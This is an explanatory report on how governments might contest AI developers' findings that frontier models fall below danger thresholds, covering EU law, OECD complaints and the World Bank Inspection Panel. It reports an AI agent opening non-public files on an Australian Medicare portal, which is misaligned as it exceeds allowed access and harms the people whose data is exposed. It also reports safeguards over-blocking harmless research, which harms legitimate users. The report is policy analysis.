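# Complaint and inspection procedures for states that dispute an AI danger-threshold finding

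## How a frontier model is found to be below a danger line

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Before releasing one, the few companies that make them test whether it could help somebody cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. They compare the results with capability thresholds they set beforehand, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A below-threshold finding is a formal conclusion by a developer or an authority that a model has not reached such a level. After that finding, the model usually goes on sale across much of the world. If the finding was wrong, the harm may occur in a country whose government took no part in the finding and has no formal procedure for contesting it.

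Thresholds became a common tool of AI policy around 2024, when they featured in the commitments from a summit in Seoul, and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI now use them too. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, which pair an ability with adequate mitigations, from red lines, which rule out an ability whatever the mitigations, but notes that practitioners do not all use the terms this way. Its 166 respondents, many of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, were surveyed in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They also worried that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Two years later, the leading companies still write their own thresholds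 and decide whether their own models exceed them.

### From testing to a published finding

The process starts with evaluation, most of which happens inside the company. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) explains that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a "helpful-only" version of a model, without any safeguards, alongside the finished one. Testers need this version because refusals of dangerous requests would hide what the model is able to do. Some tests are automated. Anthropic's automated tests for novel biological weapons include designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells will still package their genetic material. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an automated test used by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and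 asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Other tests give people access to the model, a hard scientific task and a deadline, and experts grade what they produce.

No test score shows by itself that a model is below a danger line, so someone has to interpret the results. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company's policy since February 2026 has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That model had also saturated many of the tests, scoring so near the top that they could no longer measure how capable it was. The more tests a model saturates, the more the finding depends on the judgment of the people interpreting the results.

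The developer then signs off on the finding. Under OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It adds that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but doesn't specify which ones. Anthropic says outside testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions, but it makes the decisions itself.

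Last, the developer publishes a system card, a report that accompanies the model. System cards are the main evidence outsiders get, and they are long (the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 exceeds 200 pages). Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the combined risk of its models. The public copy of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted.

### The finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company's policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, concerns known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an online guide to the policy, quotes it as covering a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic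 regards a model as having reached the second, CB-2, when it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. In its summary of the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and it chose to act as though Mythos 5.1 did. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic therefore treated the model as having crossed CB-1 despite its doubts, but did not do the same for CB-2.

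Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly in the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic lists these weaknesses in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce truly new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that non-expert users did not notice. Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards of its most capable public models, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm.

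Anthropic made this finding about its own product. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to the terms METR (2026) published, it studied whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, which is a separate threshold from the biological ones. METR worked unpaid and tested the model on five tasks over ten business days of remote access. It drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic reports that the outside testing is consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, which is fair, but METR's work provides no evidence either way on CB-2.

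Later findings rely on this one. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 was below it and Sonnet is less capable. It did the same for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, after running only automated tests on it for chemical and biological risk. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as the first judgement is right. If the judgement on Mythos 5.1 was mistaken, the mistake probably affects three more findings, and two of the models involved have narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5.

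Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, which was again found to be below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, quotes the new results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing what the test teams had submitted would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time saved had nearly doubled in about two months, but the finding stayed the same. Mowshowitz agrees with the finding but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have changed it.

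### The opposite outcome: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. A model is at Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached Critical. After more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra meets the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

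OpenAI still released the model after it crossed the line. Under the framework, a High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. OpenAI slowed the release and, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, restricted the strongest cyber functions. A threshold finding therefore often affects which safeguards a model has and who may use it without them, and less often whether it exists at all. OpenAI has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

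The August announcement also shows that a finding can be inconclusive. Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, likewise could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A government that receives such a finding knows only that the developer's tests did not settle whether the model is below the danger line.

### What a state might dispute

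An objection to a below-threshold finding can have three quite different objects, and the evidence that would settle one is useless for another.

A state may object to where the developer drew the line. For example, the wording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has changed, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes. The threshold previously referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now depends on whether the model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a health ministry might well call it a higher bar, since a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing a world-leading specialist. More testing cannot resolve this disagreement because it is about how much danger is tolerable, and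 Schuett and colleagues found no consensus among experts on how to justify any particular threshold.

A state may accept the line but deny that the model is below it. This is a factual dispute, but the facts are hard to obtain and, as a later section shows, the test results are often statistically weak. Mowshowitz has such a dispute with Anthropic over a different threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. In its cards for Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and it maintains that this has not happened. METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks that, given this estimate, the company cannot confidently deny having crossed the threshold. One answer to him is that METR's figure refers to an unreleased internal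 model and not to Mythos 5.2, although he considers the two reasonably close.

A state may instead ask only whether the developer followed its own procedure, without disputing the danger line or the assessment of the model. Anthropic commits to evaluating its models regularly against its thresholds and publishing the results. An outsider could ask whether the required tests took place, which version of the model was tested, and whether the policy allowed automated tests alone for Haiku 5.5. A reviewer with access to records can answer these questions without expertise in virology. But the answers don't establish whether the finding is correct, because a company can complete every step and still misjudge the model, or reach the right finding despite skipping a step.

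When a threshold is defined by words such as "functionally replace" and the developer has named no score that would meet it, an outsider who disputes the finding cannot easily tell whether the company misread its results or defined the threshold too vaguely for any result to cross it.

### The two errors and who pays for them

A developer can mistakenly find a model dangerous or mistakenly find it safe. Mistakenly finding it safe could cause very great harm, possibly far from the developer. A pathogen released in one country can spread to others, and a subscriber in one foreign country can use the model to attack a hospital network in another. The developer would face lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but it would bear only a small part of the total harm. Its customers abroad and their neighbours would bear much of the rest.

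Calling a safe model dangerous immediately delays the developer's releases and loses it customers. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Users can also be blocked from harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because too many of them hit harmless work, though it continued to bar virology and toxicology. Organisations whose research runs into the safeguards on Opus 5.5 can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Needless blocks harm a public-health laboratory in Nairobi just as they harm one in Boston, so a state that objects to a finding is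 weighing its safety against its own researchers' work as well as the developer's profits.

Developers still have an incentive to find their models below the threshold, because they bear the losses from excess caution quickly and in full, while the harm from too little caution is uncertain, delayed and mostly borne by others. Outsiders therefore have reason to check below-threshold findings with more suspicion than above-threshold ones. This incentive does not prove that any given finding is wrong, and developers sometimes choose caution despite it, as Anthropic did with CB-1 when it assumed the worse case.

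### Non-developing, affected and host states

A host state is the state with jurisdiction over a frontier developer, which for Anthropic and OpenAI is the United States. It has powers over the developer that other governments lack. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. An affected state is one that could suffer serious harm on its territory if a below-threshold finding were wrong. For an engineered pandemic, that could be nearly every state, including the host.

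A non-developing state is one that hosts no developer of frontier models. The term, unlike "developing country", has nothing to do with income, so it covers both Germany and Barbados. Both could file complaints against the same finding, but Germany would have more resources. It can pay for its own experts, and as an EU member it has some footing in European AI law, under which Anthropic's Irish subsidiary answers as the provider of its models. Neither government took part in the review that placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2.

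## Ways a state can object to such a finding today

As of December 2026, no law or treaty entitles a government to object to a below-threshold finding and get a ruling on it. Governments must rely on procedures that serve other purposes: European product law, a mediation service for complaints about multinational companies, their own regulators and courts, and diplomacy. Germany could do a little through these procedures, and Barbados could do almost nothing.

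### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies models by a different test from the ones developers use. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" when it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which today's frontier models easily exceed. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 therefore does not affect its classification under the Act.

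Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that spells out these duties. Under the code, each company sets its own risk levels and sends a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The AI Office can therefore see more of the reasoning behind a finding than the public, but it doesn't approve the finding before the model goes on sale.

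A company can contest its classification through a clear procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for classification, and lets it attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the company cannot substantiate those arguments, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and the provider may then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. Only the company may use this procedure, and nobody has a matching right to argue that a model is more dangerous than its maker claims.

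Article 88 reserves enforcement against model providers to the Commission, so a German regulator cannot investigate Anthropic's models itself. It may ask the Commission to investigate where that is necessary and proportionate for the regulator's own work, but the Commission has no deadline for answering and no duty to agree.

Businesses that build a model into their own products, which the Act calls downstream providers, have a firmer right to complain. Under Article 89, a Munich company that uses Claude in hospital software could lodge a complaint setting out the facts and the provisions it believes Anthropic broke. It would have to argue that Anthropic's testing fell short of its legal duties, not just that the finding is wrong. The company also has a good reason to keep quiet, because its product depends on Anthropic.

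The independent experts on the Act's scientific panel, whom the Commission selects, are best placed to dispute a finding on its merits. Under Article 90 they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A member state can call on these experts to help with its own enforcement, but it cannot make them issue an alert.

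Once the Commission takes up a case, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, when the company's documents aren't enough to show whether it complied or when there is a systemic risk to investigate. The AI Office can demand access to the model through its programming interface or more directly, including to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice.

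They also protect only the EU. The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU's market, and the Commission acts on risks "at Union level". A cyberattack that hit only Kenyan hospitals would probably not qualify. Recalling the model from the European market wouldn't take it away from customers in Kenya, although a company might prefer one policy worldwide.

One procedure in the Act lets governments object formally to each other's safety decisions. It covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting emergency patients, but not the models inside them. When a national authority finds that a system presents a risk and the company doesn't fix it, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its own market, and it must notify the other member states. Under Article 81, their authorities have three months to object. The Commission then consults the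 authority and the company, and normally decides within six months whether the ban was justified. If so, every member state must act against the product; otherwise, the first state must lift its ban.

This procedure is for objecting to a decision that a state considers too strict. A country that thinks its neighbour is too lenient has no decision to object to, but it can impose its own ban, which forces the other member states to consider the question. That would be the best option for a member state with doubts about a model, but Article 75 puts the AI Office in charge of a system when the same company makes both the system and the model, as with Claude and ChatGPT. National authorities are mostly left with the products that other firms build on top of them.

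A state outside the EU has none of these rights. Barbados, for example, has no authority that could make a request under Article 88, cannot call on the panel's experts and has no seat on the board of member states that the AI Office consults. It might try Article 85, which lets any natural or legal person, wherever they live, complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The authority would only have to take the complaint into account, and would still need the Commission to act against a model. In *Venezuela v Council* (2021), the Court of Justice accepted that a non-EU state can sue to annul an EU measure that directly concerns it. But a below-threshold finding is a company's decision, so Barbados would have no EU measure to challenge.

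### Complaints to OECD contact points

About fifty governments have promised to promote the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The Guidelines are recommendations to companies on matters such as human rights, the environment and consumer protection. Since a 2023 revision, they have also explicitly covered the care a company should take over the technology it develops and sells. Each of these governments must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints that a company has ignored the Guidelines. Trade unions and campaign groups file most of the complaints, but the rules refer broadly to interested parties and do not plainly exclude governments.

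A complaint normally goes to the contact point of the country where the problem arose. If that country hasn't joined the Guidelines, as Barbados hasn't, the complaint goes to the company's home country. For Anthropic or OpenAI, that means the American contact point, in the State Department. The contact point first decides whether the complaint has enough substance and connection to the company's activities. It then offers mediation, which either side can decline, and at the end publishes a statement that may include recommendations. Some contact points also state whether the company breached the Guidelines, but the American one traditionally does not. No contact point can order a company to change a product or hand over evidence.

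In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International, a British company, had supplied spyware that Bahrain used against activists. The contact point criticised Gamma's lack of due diligence and of a human rights policy, but it could not verify whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain. A complaint about a threshold finding would probably have a similar result. The contact point could comment on whether the developer took proper care, but it would see the test records only if the developer volunteered them.

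Mediation can still influence a company that worries about its reputation. In 2014, after a complaint from the conservation group WWF and a worldwide campaign, the oil company SOCO agreed not to drill in Virunga National Park in Congo without UNESCO's consent. A comparable settlement with an AI developer might let independent experts see the unpublished results behind a finding. That would help a government, as long as it had another way to put pressure on the company.

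### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. The incident gave a state that does not develop such systems an actual intrusion to complain about, rather than only a doubtful test result.

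Australia's best claims against OpenAI were under its own law. Australian privacy law reaches foreign companies that do business in the country, so the privacy regulator could investigate and ask for documents. The police could consider the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, but it depends on what a person knew and intended, and the people running the agent may not have intended any such access. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses who are in Australia, but it cannot make an engineer in San Francisco attend or bring the agent's logs.

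Australia could ask the US government for help in collecting evidence under the two countries' treaty on criminal matters, or raise the incident as an ally. It could also argue that the United States had failed to stop a company on its soil from causing serious harm abroad, a kind of claim that states take to the International Court of Justice. A California law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. It also allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties against developers, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and an increased danger of catastrophe, so an agent reading some files might not qualify.

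None of this would have obliged anyone to test the model again, although a reviewer of a threshold finding would want to consider an intrusion as evidence. If getting into the portal took great skill, the intrusion would bear on whether the developer put the model at the right level for cyberattacks. If the portal was poorly protected, the intrusion would be better evidence of how well OpenAI controlled the agent than of what the model can do. Australia could not find out from the outside which was the case.

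It also had to wait about three months for the news. In Europe, the code of practice requires OpenAI to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. If the portal had belonged to an EU country and the episode had counted as serious, that government would probably have known much sooner.

### The June directive on foreign access

In June, a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for about 18 days. The host state had judged that a danger existed, and users in other countries lost the models as a result. Their governments might well have wanted to dispute that judgment. A security team in Warsaw using Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own networks would have had to stop, whether or not the danger was real.

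No rule obliged Washington to show other governments its evidence or hear their objections. Even Americans have little recourse against such decisions. If the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for these controls, then Congress had exempted it from the general statute under which people challenge federal agencies in court. A foreign government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the United States had restricted trade. The United States would reply, as it has in other disputes, that a state's judgement about its own national security is not open to review.

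A foreign government that itself believes a model is dangerous has to persuade Washington or the company, or else restrict the model in its own market. A ban protects the country only partially, because determined users may still get around it and attackers can use the model from countries without one.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Several governments want a body that would give them more of a say. The furthest-reaching proposal signed by leaders is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to trusted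 evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The wording about convening leaves a gap for a state that doubts a below-threshold finding. The institution can call states together only after somebody decides that a model crossed a threshold, and at present the developer decides. In these disputes, the developer maintains that its model did not cross, so nobody would call a meeting. The promise to "enable verification" could close this gap if it let the institution check negative findings as well as positive ones, but the signatories did not say whether it does.

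The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, so the call lacked the two countries that produce the strongest models. It is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and make developers liable. This would probably be faster, but the EU and the US would decide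 whom to pursue, and other governments would still have no right to start a case.

Well before the call, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration has since preferred a voluntary accord with six companies, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in October that voluntary commitments are not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a registry might have shortened Australia's wait. A few days earlier, the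 EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, but at best that is true only for people inside the EU.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be headquartered in Shanghai. Its announced purposes were to cooperate on innovation, narrow gaps between countries in access to AI, and work jointly on governance. They did not include hearing complaints about particular models. The founding charters of international organisations often include a clause on disputes, but it usually covers disagreements between members about the charter itself. An objection to a finding by an American company would almost certainly fall outside such a clause.

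France, absent in September, organised its own declaration on 9 November, in a remote meeting that Britain's prime minister also joined. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call and commits participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and that non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, but that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. The directory would help an outside government compare different developers' tests, but it would leave out the results that would settle a dispute over biological weapons, because developers would call them sensitive.

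By late November, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets. Governments could impose this condition without American consent, and companies would take the threat seriously from a market as large as the EU's. A small country would have to act with others.

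Neither of the two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 hears complaints. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess existing research, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Its first report found that guardrails are trailing capabilities, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, first held in Geneva in July 2026. A government could raise a doubtful finding in a speech at the Dialogue, and the panel could study how reliable such findings are in general, but neither body can investigate a company or require it to produce evidence.

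On 23 November Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its organisers wanted common principles that countries could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said there that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. A right to object would do little for a government with nobody who could read a 200-page system card critically. Capacity was the summit's other main theme. The *Bridgetown Call to Action* urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

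At the summit, Guterres also asked member states to begin discussions on a risk-management framework, according to dpa-AFX. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes a stronger version, in which they would develop the framework within the next year and back it with "independent and credible oversight". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them to act. Neither version includes a way for a state to question a finding about a particular model.

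## Complaints that an institution broke its own rules: the World Bank Inspection Panel

Since the 1990s, people who believe that a development project financed by the World Bank has harmed them, or will, have been able to complain to the Inspection Panel, whose three members are independent of the Bank's management. The Panel examines whether the Bank followed its own written policies and whether any failure to do so caused the harm, but not whether the project is a good idea. Frontier AI developers also write their own safety policies, so an outside body could in principle examine a below-threshold finding in the same way.

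### Why the Bank created the Panel

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river and for the dam's canals. The reservoir would flood the villages of about 100,000 people, many of whom had no formal title to their land and so no clear claim to compensation. After years of protest by the Narmada Bachao Andolan movement, the Bank's president appointed an independent review. It reported in 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993, and in September the Bank's Board created the Inspection Panel. The Board's Executive Directors represent the member governments and approve the loans.

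The villagers on the Narmada got a single review after a long international campaign. A standing panel let people elsewhere ask for a review without first organising such a campaign. Dustin Schäfer, a campaigner who wrote his doctorate on the subject, argues in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the Bank's management and several member states never fully accepted the Panel.

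### How a complaint proceeds

The World Bank (2025) set the current rules in a March 2025 resolution, and the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) give the details.

Two or more people in the borrowing country who share a concern can file a complaint in their own language, and can ask for their names to be kept confidential. A local representative can file for them, but a foreign one can do so only if the Board agrees that no suitable local representative is available. In special cases of serious alleged violations, a single Executive Director can also ask for an investigation, and the Board as a whole can order one at any time. A member government can therefore seek an investigation through its Executive Director, although a country with its own director, such as Germany, is better placed than one that shares a director, as Barbados does with Canada, Ireland and several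 Caribbean countries.

Complainants must first raise the problem with the Bank's management. They can file a complaint while the Bank is still considering a project, and for most newer projects they have until 15 months after the loan closes.

Complainants must describe harm that they have suffered or are likely to suffer, and attribute it to something the Bank did or failed to do in violation of its operational policies. They don't need to know which policy was violated. Guidance notes and advice on good practice don't count as policy. The Panel measures harm against what would have happened without the project, so not receiving a promised benefit doesn't count as harm.

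The Panel has 15 business days to register the complaint, ask for more information or reject it. Management then has 21 business days to respond. It can argue that it complied, admit that it failed to comply and promise to fix the problem, blame the borrower or other outside causes, or accept part of the blame. The Panel has up to 21 more business days to check whether the complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate. At this stage it looks for a plausible link between the project and a serious harm, but it is not allowed to state whether the Bank broke its rules.

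The Board must authorise the investigation, but the Panel's recommendation to investigate takes effect unless an Executive Director asks for a discussion within a set period, currently ten business days. Even then, the directors can discuss only technical questions of eligibility, such as whether the complainants live in the borrowing country. This restriction prevents the directors from deciding the case before anyone has looked into it.

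Before the Panel starts work, a separate Dispute Resolution Service offers mediation to the complainants and the borrowing government, who have 30 business days to accept or decline. Mediation can last a year, or 18 months if both sides agree. If they settle, the Panel closes the case without ruling on whether the Bank complied, except on issues the settlement leaves out.

If there is no settlement, the Panel publishes an investigation plan within six weeks and aims to finish within six months after that. Its strongest power is access to the Bank's staff and all relevant Bank records. It can also hire experts and visit the project, but it needs the government's consent to inspect in the country. It reports to the Board and the Bank's president on whether the Bank complied with its policies. The complainants get the table of findings. After signing a confidentiality agreement, they also have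 two working days to read the full report in a Bank office, but they cannot copy it. The public can read the report after the Board has considered it.

Management has six weeks from receiving the report to propose an action plan, and it must consult the people affected about the plan. The Board approves the plan, and management monitors its own progress. The Panel or the Bank's internal auditors can check that progress only if the Board agrees. The Panel decides what to recommend by answering eight yes-or-no questions about things like how urgent the harm is and whether the complainants risk retaliation. It recommends no check if fewer than three answers are yes, a review of documents if three to five are, and a visit if six or more are.

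If every step takes the full time and nobody opts for mediation, about 13 months pass between the complaint and the action plan. That may be tolerable for a dam that takes ten years to build, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Opus 5.5. At this pace, several newer models would be out before a ruling on an AI model arrived.

### What the Panel cannot do

The Panel investigates the Bank and has no authority over the borrower. If a government beats protesters or withholds compensation, the Panel can only examine whether the Bank supervised its loan as its policies require. It rejects complaints about matters that are solely the borrower's responsibility. The resolution allows the Panel to draw general lessons from its cases but bars it from advising on the merits of any particular policy, so it cannot criticise a weak rule that the Bank has followed.

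The Panel has no power to delay or stop a project. If it comes across a risk of imminent or irreversible harm, it can alert the Board and senior management, who decide what to do. Construction can therefore continue while the Panel investigates whether the Bank should have financed it.

The Panel also does not recommend remedies. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), which reviews the Bank's complaints bodies, lists this among the Panel's limitations, along with the need for the Board to approve each investigation. The Board has authority to interpret the resolution. When a question concerns the Bank's own rights and obligations, the Panel must seek advice from the Bank's legal department, which also advises the management under investigation.

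By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), or about six a year. They concerned projects in 56 countries, 26 of them in Africa, according to Down To Earth's version of the article. Only a minority led to a full investigation. In the 2025 financial year the Panel handled eight new complaints and registered six, according to a summary on the document-sharing site WPS of the Panel's annual report.

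The task force found that the Panel receives fewer complaints, relative to the Bank's lending, than comparable bodies at other development banks, and that its conditions for accepting complaints are more complicated and restrictive. Many people who live near a project have never heard of the Panel, and the Bank doesn't require borrowers to tell them. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the Bank rarely breaks its rules.

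### The Qinghai project

The case most relevant to AI began with a decision about a project's risk. In the late 1990s the Bank put each project into one of three environmental categories. Category A required a full environmental assessment, category B a more limited analysis, and category C none. The Bank's policy called for a full assessment when a project was likely to cause significant harm that might be sensitive, irreversible and diverse, and an annex listed the kinds of project that usually belonged in A. Placing a project in B was therefore much like a below-threshold finding, because the Bank considered the danger too small for its strictest checks. The project's manager made the initial decision, with the agreement of the Bank's regional environment unit.

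The World Bank Inspection Panel's *The Qinghai Project* (2000) covers one component of the China Western Poverty Reduction Project. China wanted to move 57,775 poor farmers from the east of Qinghai province to newly irrigated land about 450 kilometres to the west, in a prefecture officially designated as Tibetan and Mongolian. The plan included a 40-metre dam, 85 kilometres of canals and new towns, and would more than double the population of the receiving county. The Bank would lend $40 million for this component.

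The Bank put the project in category B in January 1998. Nobody involved in the decision had yet visited the area where the farmers would settle, and the staff did not have detailed maps. They also assumed that the project would not force anyone to move, but it would disrupt the lives of about 4,000 people already there, most of them herders who took their animals through the site twice a year.

A consultant the Bank had hired to handle the environmental assessment visited the area and, in March 1998, recommended moving the project to category A. Senior staff sent him a long reply defending B. Management knew about the disagreement but did not intervene, and in April the project stayed in B. The same consultant had drafted the instructions for the assessments, and he supervised the work, reviewed the results and recommended that the Bank accept them.

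The decision might have stood if the Tibet Information Network, a news and research group, had not published an article about the project in April 1999. As criticism spread, the Bank asked several of its senior experts for advice. One told management that the project belonged in category A on at least eight grounds. Another advised it to admit a well-intentioned mistake. A third thought that the project would be category A under the Bank's newer rules, but that category B had been consistent with the region's usual practice. A senior official told the Panel that environmental staff had not pushed harder because project budgets paid part of their salaries and "they don't want to bite the hand that feeds them".

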